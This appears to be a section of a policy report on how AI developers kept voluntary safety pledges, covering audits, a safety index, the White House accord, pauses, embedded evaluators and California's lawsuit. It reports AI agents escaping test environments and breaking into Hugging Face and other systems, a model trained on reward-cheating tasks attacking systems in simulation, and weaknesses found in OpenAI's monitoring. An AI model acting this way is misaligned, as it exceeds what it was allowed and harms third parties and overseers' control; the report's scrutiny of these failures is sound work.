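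The study gives two figures for its lowest score, which is for protecting weights. The summary gives 17 per cent, counting Palantir as having no points, while the detailed results give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23 per cent. The higher figure is probably right, because the study's overall average of 53 per cent is consistent only with it. Either way, at least ten companies had published nothing that earned a point for security. Some had little to protect because they largely did not develop models, but this was also the lowest-scoring promise among the six Forum members.

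### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers much more than one set of promises. The Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades on the American scale, from 4 points (A) to 0 (F).

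| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Sharing information | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
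| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | F |

"Existential safety" refers to a company's preparation for AI that people might lose control of. Every company did badly here, partly because nobody has shown how to control such a system. OpenAI's overall grade fell from a C+ in the previous edition, but its score was only 0.02 short of another C+, so the fall means very little.

The index also provides a test of the Seoul commitments. Seven of the nine companies were among the first signatories. About 16 months after the deadline, five of those had published frameworks, but Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu) had not. This is the clearest broken promise in either audit, because checking it only requires finding out whether the document exists. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which were not among the first signatories, had no framework either. Signing may have made some difference, but two non-signatories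 are too few for a comparison, and American and European laws were also starting to require similar documents.

The reviewers found that the published frameworks were often unclear about what would happen after a bad test result. Few of the thresholds were numerical. OpenAI's leaders could overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it was unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the decision to release a model. A company could comply fully with a framework like this and still release any model it wanted.

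Outside checks were also weak. The index found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their outside testers. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, saying that the testing was complete only "after some period of broad internal use". Testing on that schedule may protect customers, but it would be too late to prevent any harm the model did while the developer's staff were already using it.

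### When stopping became expensive

The promise to pause is the most expensive commitment in these documents, because a developer may have to hold back its best model while competitors sell theirs. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came too close to a danger threshold.

In April 2025, OpenAI changed its framework to allow it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 policy dropped the company's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The index describes the replacement as "consideration" of a pause, depending on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute warns that conditions like these encourage "a collective race to the bottom". One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat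 had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

There is a reasonable case for making such promises conditional, because stopping alone protects few people once the same danger is available elsewhere. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model, and a competitor already offers one that would help them all. If 90 would use the competitor's model anyway, a careful developer's safeguards stop at most ten of them, while the developer still faces all the delays and lost customers. If it stopped, it could also leave the field to companies that care less about safety.

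The argument for a conditional promise is weaker when several companies make one. Suppose five developers each have a 10 per cent chance in a given year of dropping a safeguard for reasons of their own. If their promises are unconditional, each safeguard has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the year. If all five will drop theirs once any one does, that chance falls to 59 per cent. This is the worst case, because OpenAI's clause permits a change but doesn't require one. A conditional promise could deter a rival from dropping its safeguard first, if the rival wanted the others to keep theirs. But a company that doesn't believe in the danger, or is desperate to catch up, would have little reason to care whether they did.

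The argument also depends on what competitors have actually done. A rival's model changes how much good a safeguard can do only after the rival releases it, but the prospect of a release next month creates just as much commercial pressure. A company that judges for itself whether its competitors' safeguards are "comparable" can easily confuse a possible release with an actual one.

The four companies may not have broken the Seoul commitments by weakening these pledges. All four (Google signed for DeepMind) had promised not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. However, the same document let them revise their approach and give their reasons. A company could therefore publicly withdraw the most important part of its promise and claim that it had followed the procedure.

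The index reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause within days of each other in 2026, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one too. But their support depended on other well-resourced companies, including some in China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to stop first. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model would behave the same way. This position also requires no action from a company until the others agree.

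Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026, and sought defence partnerships. Anthropic did keep a narrower promise. Concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model and lost a Pentagon contract as a result.

Some revisions expanded the frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic's provides for outside reviews of its risk reports. Several developers now promise to examine more dangers but commit to less if they find one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the index that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

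### Does cost explain which promises companies keep?

The burden on companies explains fairly well which commitments they kept most and least. Five of the seven Seoul signatories in the index published a framework, which takes some staff time and may please customers and legislators. Four of those five later weakened or dropped their pledges to stop. Keeping those pledges could have meant losing their position in the market.

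Whether companies keep a promise seems to depend as much on what they gain from it as on what it costs them. All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study published something about what their models could do, but only five published the results of safety evaluations. Both kinds of document are inexpensive to publish. But a report on a model's abilities also advertises the model, and Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score to market forces. Customers and lawyers, however, may learn about a model's faults from a safety evaluation. The 2016 braking pledge succeeded partly because the companies that made it also benefited from keeping it.

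The low score for protecting model weights also fits. Good security is expensive, slows down a company's own researchers and is invisible to customers, and much of the harm from a theft would fall on third parties. Another possible explanation is that companies keep their security measures secret because describing them in detail may help a thief. Meta, the only Forum member with no points for this promise, was then letting the public download its main model, so it had less reason to guard that model's weights.

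Some results don't fit the cost explanation. No company received the point for helping the public understand AI, which must be among the cheapest of the 30 items and would make good publicity. Anthropic received full marks for red-teaming, which takes skilled people and delays a release, but none for applying AI to society's greatest challenges, which might have brought it praise and customers. Vague wording probably explains part of this, because a company can't easily prove it kept a promise whose meaning is unclear.

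The companies also differ in size and in how they market themselves. Google can afford a team for almost every promise. Anthropic is much smaller, but it advertises itself as the careful developer and so has more to lose from a poor score. The study did not adjust for these differences, so its ranking does not show how willing each company would be to pay for a precaution that brought it no benefit.

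### What a public score misses

Wang and colleagues gave no point when they found no evidence, so a company that kept a promise without documenting it scored the same as one that ignored it. If one company took 24 of the 30 promised actions but documented only 18, and another took 18 and documented them all, both would score 60 per cent. The records of reactor violations had a similar problem.

This is a serious limitation for security and for information that companies share privately with governments, but it excuses companies less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues point out that for every item on model-weight security, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so others could probably say more without helping thieves. They also praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each one. It is reasonable to expect some public evidence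 from companies that made their promises in public.

Wang and colleagues were also generous in giving credit for a helpful step even if the company was doing something else that worked against it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. But the researchers rejected some of the companies' claims about themselves. Meta had said that it fulfilled its promise to share information on risks with other companies and governments by publishing information about its models, but the researchers wanted evidence of something beyond public documents. Salesforce claimed credit for a reward scheme for finding security faults but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

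A company's practice can also differ from its published policy. The index's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was of reasonable quality, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. They also found gaps between policy and practice at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud. These cases came to light because employees complained or journalists investigated. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify what companies claim and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

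Two of the index's graders are advocates of regulation. Stuart Russell campaigns for it, and Sneha Revanur runs a youth group that does the same. The Institute's two-page summary of the index says the aim is to create "reputational pressure" on the companies. Some of the indicators also reward agreement with the Institute's outlook. A company can gain credit for answering the Institute's survey, or for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company whose executives oppose such a ban could therefore score lower without being less careful.

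These biases matter more for the grades than for the facts they are based on. Whether OpenAI's management deserves a C for governance is a matter of opinion, but anyone can read the company's framework to see who may overrule its safety advisers. The two audits also ranked the companies they both covered in a similar order, with OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of Google, and Google ahead of Meta, although they used different questions and graders. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both audits relied heavily on what companies had published, so they would tend to overrate a careless company that writes good documents.

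### Auditors under the White House accord

The accord of September 2026 would let someone from outside the company see what these researchers could not. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the one-page document with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

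Each company agreed to four layers of control. It would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from breaking into other computer systems. An internal team, then an outside auditor or evaluator, would check that this monitoring worked. A committee of independent directors would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Basu (2026) summarized part of the agreement's message as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

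The accord's first version had no deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December that each company would hire its auditor by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls would follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies would "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. These deadlines make the accord easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments, since hiring an auditor by a set date is a yes-or-no requirement.

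The value of the audits will be harder to judge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The auditor has to assess whether a company's controls operate "as intended", a test that resembles the certificate in Responsible Care and that a weak control can pass. The auditor's reports go to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them.

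The six companies could copy the Gujarat reforms without a law by paying into a common fund that assigned the auditors and had their work re-checked. The companies would still lack a regulator to read the reports and act on them.

The federal government has a separate, voluntary process for officials to examine frontier models before release, which Trump ordered in June 2026. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked him to publish the still-confidential framework for these reviews. Developers do not pay the officials, who may therefore be more willing than a hired auditor to report a serious fault. But without the framework, outsiders cannot tell what the officials test for or what they expect a company to do if its model fails.

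## Observed conduct of AI developers under pressure

In the summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Both companies then had to decide how much work to stop. These decisions are more informative than the audits' scores because stopping was expensive and competitors could carry on.

### The summer's incidents

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. They attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also got into four other services. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had accessed real systems without authorisation in three incidents. An outside evaluator's test environment had been connected to the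 internet by mistake. Days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions online in one of its tests. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the Institute had given that model internet access on purpose and found no real-world harm.

OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented the July attack. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, judging by later tests, the protections on its public products would have stopped the attack. The experimental agents ran without those protections. OpenAI had also been monitoring the training runs it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools.

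Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) includes a clear case of production pressure. Anthropic trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and are rewarded for success. By the spring, it was producing new tasks faster than it could check them for faults, and reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms. Some of the faulty tasks rewarded cheating. To see what such tasks do to a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 of them. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic suspects that the faulty tasks contributed to its real incidents. Anthropic ran the experiment itself, but the result is easier to believe because it reflects badly on the company.

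Nobody seems to have been hurt, and Amodei described the economic damage from the Hugging Face attack as minimal. But there were far more incidents than the first announcements suggested. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One of the admissions that followed the July attack concerned an Australian government website (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Anthropic began looking for its own incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the first one. An organisation whose systems an agent has entered may therefore depend on the developer to search its records and disclose what it finds.

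### What the two companies stopped

| Restraint | Before or after harm | How long | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards part of a training run, February | Before | Three days of training lost | Anthropic's account, published in August |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its practice tasks, April | Before | About a month | The same |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models | After the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI's account |
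| Anthropic pauses outside cyber tests and its riskier training | After its own incidents | Several weeks for the training | Anthropic's account |
| OpenAI delays its Astra model, August | Before any known harm by Astra | Several weeks | Test results chosen by OpenAI |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | After a model reached the internet | 11 days | OpenAI's account; outside reviewers had not verified its repairs |
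| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Before release | Planned October release dropped | Press report |

Anthropic's steps in the spring were the most expensive that either company took before an incident forced it to act. During the April freeze it found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks it was using. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features. Some of this was ordinary self-protection, since Anthropic had just built a model valuable enough to attract well-equipped thieves, and a model that learns to cheat is a worse product. The effort overlooked tests run by outside evaluators, where the July incidents happened.

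OpenAI's first pause came after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. It does quantify one continuing expense, monitoring, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A company that spent $1 billion a year running those models would spend about $200 million more on monitoring. This will be a better test of OpenAI's commitment than the two-week pause was, because the company will have to fund monitoring every year.

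OpenAI and Anthropic both partly slowed down, but each was responding to its own incidents rather than following the other. Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented the two companies as publicly diverging. Then on 31 August Anthropic revealed that it had also paused some training for several weeks after its July incidents. Both of Anthropic's statements can be true, since it had stopped only the riskier part of the work, but for much of August outsiders believed that only OpenAI had slowed down. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* judged Anthropic's training pause to be the smaller of the two.

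The repairs OpenAI made during its first pause were not enough. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and about three weeks later a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, for 11 days (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had exploited. Finding and fixing such weaknesses is a good reason to pause, and a company that cared only about appearances would probably not have published the results. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. When they reported in October, they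 had not verified OpenAI's claim to have patched those affecting its production safeguards.

### Two delayed models

On 7 August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, a model that had no part in the Hugging Face attack, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of cyberattack capability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

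Less than a month later, OpenAI concluded that Astra *had* reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It planned to restrict the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group at first. In one of OpenAI's tests, the previous model, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack surrounding systems in 56 per cent of trials, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement if the test is fair. OpenAI attributes it to several long-running projects, so we can't tell how much the delay contributed. The company also set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result acceptable, while rewriting the framework.

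The case of GPT-6.1 Astra better supports the view that companies will restrain themselves. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up sales before the model had harmed anyone, and no licensing law blocked the release. Still, an agent that exceeds its instructions endangers the customer who pays for it, so companies also have commercial reasons to fix this kind of fault. OpenAI had begun releasing the earlier Astra only weeks before, which would have made the delay easier to accept.

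### Staff as enforcers

Employees seem to have had some influence on these decisions. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. The company's heads of safety systems and ethics had both recently left. Freedman was speculating about why the others stayed, but companies have good reason to listen to researchers who can easily find work at a competitor.

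Amodei thinks pressure from staff can also spread good practice between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the employers they turned down, and that those employers almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that commercial competition also creates a race to the bottom. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits value. Engineers can also object to a dangerous test only if they have heard about it, and many of the faults in 2026 went unnoticed until after an incident.

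### Calls for someone else to set the pace

By August, many AI developers' employees had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked for coordination on the speed of development. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm they had done so. He did not want training to stop. Zuckerberg later rejected the proposal.

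Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that parts of the second were "legally challenging" and would need government support. This is plausible, since competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law.

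Altman promised that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but added that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents responsible were experimental ones that OpenAI was still testing.

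President Trump refused to support a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports both reactions. Trump's objection is about losing a race between countries. Neither he nor the newspaper argues, as Zuckerberg does, that each company already has sufficient reason to take care on its own.

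At the end of November, Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law:

- companies would have to assess the risks of their models
- companies would have to test their models and submit to audits
- developers would have to accept embedded evaluators
- speed limits would prevent AI from fully taking over its own development
- the law would also pace progress at the frontier more generally

He still rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

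### Why would a company ask for regulation?

One explanation is that these executives sincerely believe that the risks are growing and that a company that slowed down alone would lose its place. The companies' conduct in 2026 partly supports this. Both could stop some work for days or weeks, but neither stopped for long, and Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a benefit that a company pausing alone would not have. He had also asked for government powers over risky AI systems in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, before the Hugging Face attack.

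The other explanation is that a successful company wants rules that protect its position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on how fast anyone may improve would also make it harder for the company in third place to catch up. A requirement to admit evaluators would burden Anthropic less than its competitors, because Anthropic has already arranged for some. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can create a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting the industry police itself.

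A company that wanted comfortable rules would probably ask for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and protects compliant companies from lawsuits. Amodei instead wants a federal law that is mainly a minimum states can exceed, and he wants courts to be able to hold a company liable even if it followed the rules. Those positions would leave Anthropic more exposed to state regulation and lawsuits, which counts against the most cynical interpretation of his proposal. The proposal's speed limits fit that interpretation better, and they matter more to competitors.

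Amodei may sincerely want rules and also want to protect Anthropic's lead, just as reactor owners in 1979 wanted safer plants and also feared what the government might do to them. If he is sincere, his request is well-informed testimony that voluntary restraint has reached its limit at his company. If he is mainly protecting Anthropic's lead, we can infer little from it about how far the company could slow down alone. In either case, a legislature can judge the proposed rules on their merits.

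### What happened to the evaluator pledge

The promise to admit outside evaluators is a useful test because both companies made it publicly within hours of each other, and no law required it. Six days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture. In October, Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) and *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describe these steps.

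OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that they get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including unreleased models and training data. But according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the access was much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

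An employee who notices something alarming may not want to report it while the company is listening. At Peach Bottom, reports from shift workers revealed what inspectors had missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks neither company has provided full employee-like access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

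A competitor did copy a precaution, but in a less demanding form. The funding is also a weakness. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, but that there is no settled system for paying them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture's main business includes helping companies use AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Neither company has announced safeguards like those in Gujarat, where an auditor could not lose a client by reporting bad news.

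### What the law already requires

California law now requires some of what developers once promised voluntarily. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and must not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. In effect, each company still decides what its framework contains, and the law does not require an outside audit. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, although a model that deceives its developer's monitoring can also count in some circumstances. The first of these definitions would not have required anyone to report the Hugging Face attack to the state.

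New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and generally gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union's AI Act goes further in some respects. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue.

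Whether a fine deters a developer depends partly on its size. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in revenue and could save $200 million a year by dropping its monitoring. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove 200 violations a year to cancel the saving. A European fine could reach $600 million, which would make monitoring worthwhile if the developer saw more than a one-in-three chance of paying it. But the fine would have to apply to the failure to monitor, and regulators have little experience proving such failures.

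It is hard to find a change in conduct that clearly came from these laws. California's took effect in January and was in force throughout the summer's incidents, but the main pauses followed the incidents. The law did produce documents. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with it and kept a separate policy "for real". An innocent explanation is that a company may want to aim higher than the law requires without being penalized whenever it falls short. But the company can still break promises made outside the legal document without being fined.

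### California sues

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and at least 80 incidents in which, he says, the company lost control of its agents. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his view that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has been open about its efforts to fix the problem. No court has tested the allegations.

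Bonta is relying on general laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The demand for profits could partly avoid the liability gap, because it depends on what the company gained by skipping a precaution rather than on how much harm followed. A court would still have to calculate that gain.

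California Attorney General Rob Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public documents, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, even a government with subpoena power has struggled to learn what the company knows about its own tests.

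California had reasons to be lenient with AI companies. The Los Angeles Times reports that they had attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The suit is some evidence that the state has not become a captured regulator, though it came four months after the attack, too late to prevent it.

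### Acting with investigators and investors watching

All of these companies acted under outside pressure. Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and was also examining Anthropic (TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). OpenAI announced its evaluators on the day he sued it. It must have negotiated the agreements earlier, but by then it already knew about the investigation. It said that the programme also supported its commitments under the White House accord.

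The planned share offerings are harder to interpret. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft of the documents it would need to sell shares. Investors want fast growth, which is a reason to keep training, but they also dislike lawsuits and sudden bans, so a company has reason to pause after an incident and disclose it publicly. A company preparing to sell shares has more reason than usual to look careful, and it may behave differently after the sale.

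Anthropic's decisions in February and April are the least affected by these pressures, because they came before the summer's incidents and the investigations that followed. California's law was already in force, but it did not require Anthropic to discard three days of training or stop work on new features. However, the detailed account comes from a post Anthropic published at the end of August, when it badly needed to show that it had been careful all along.
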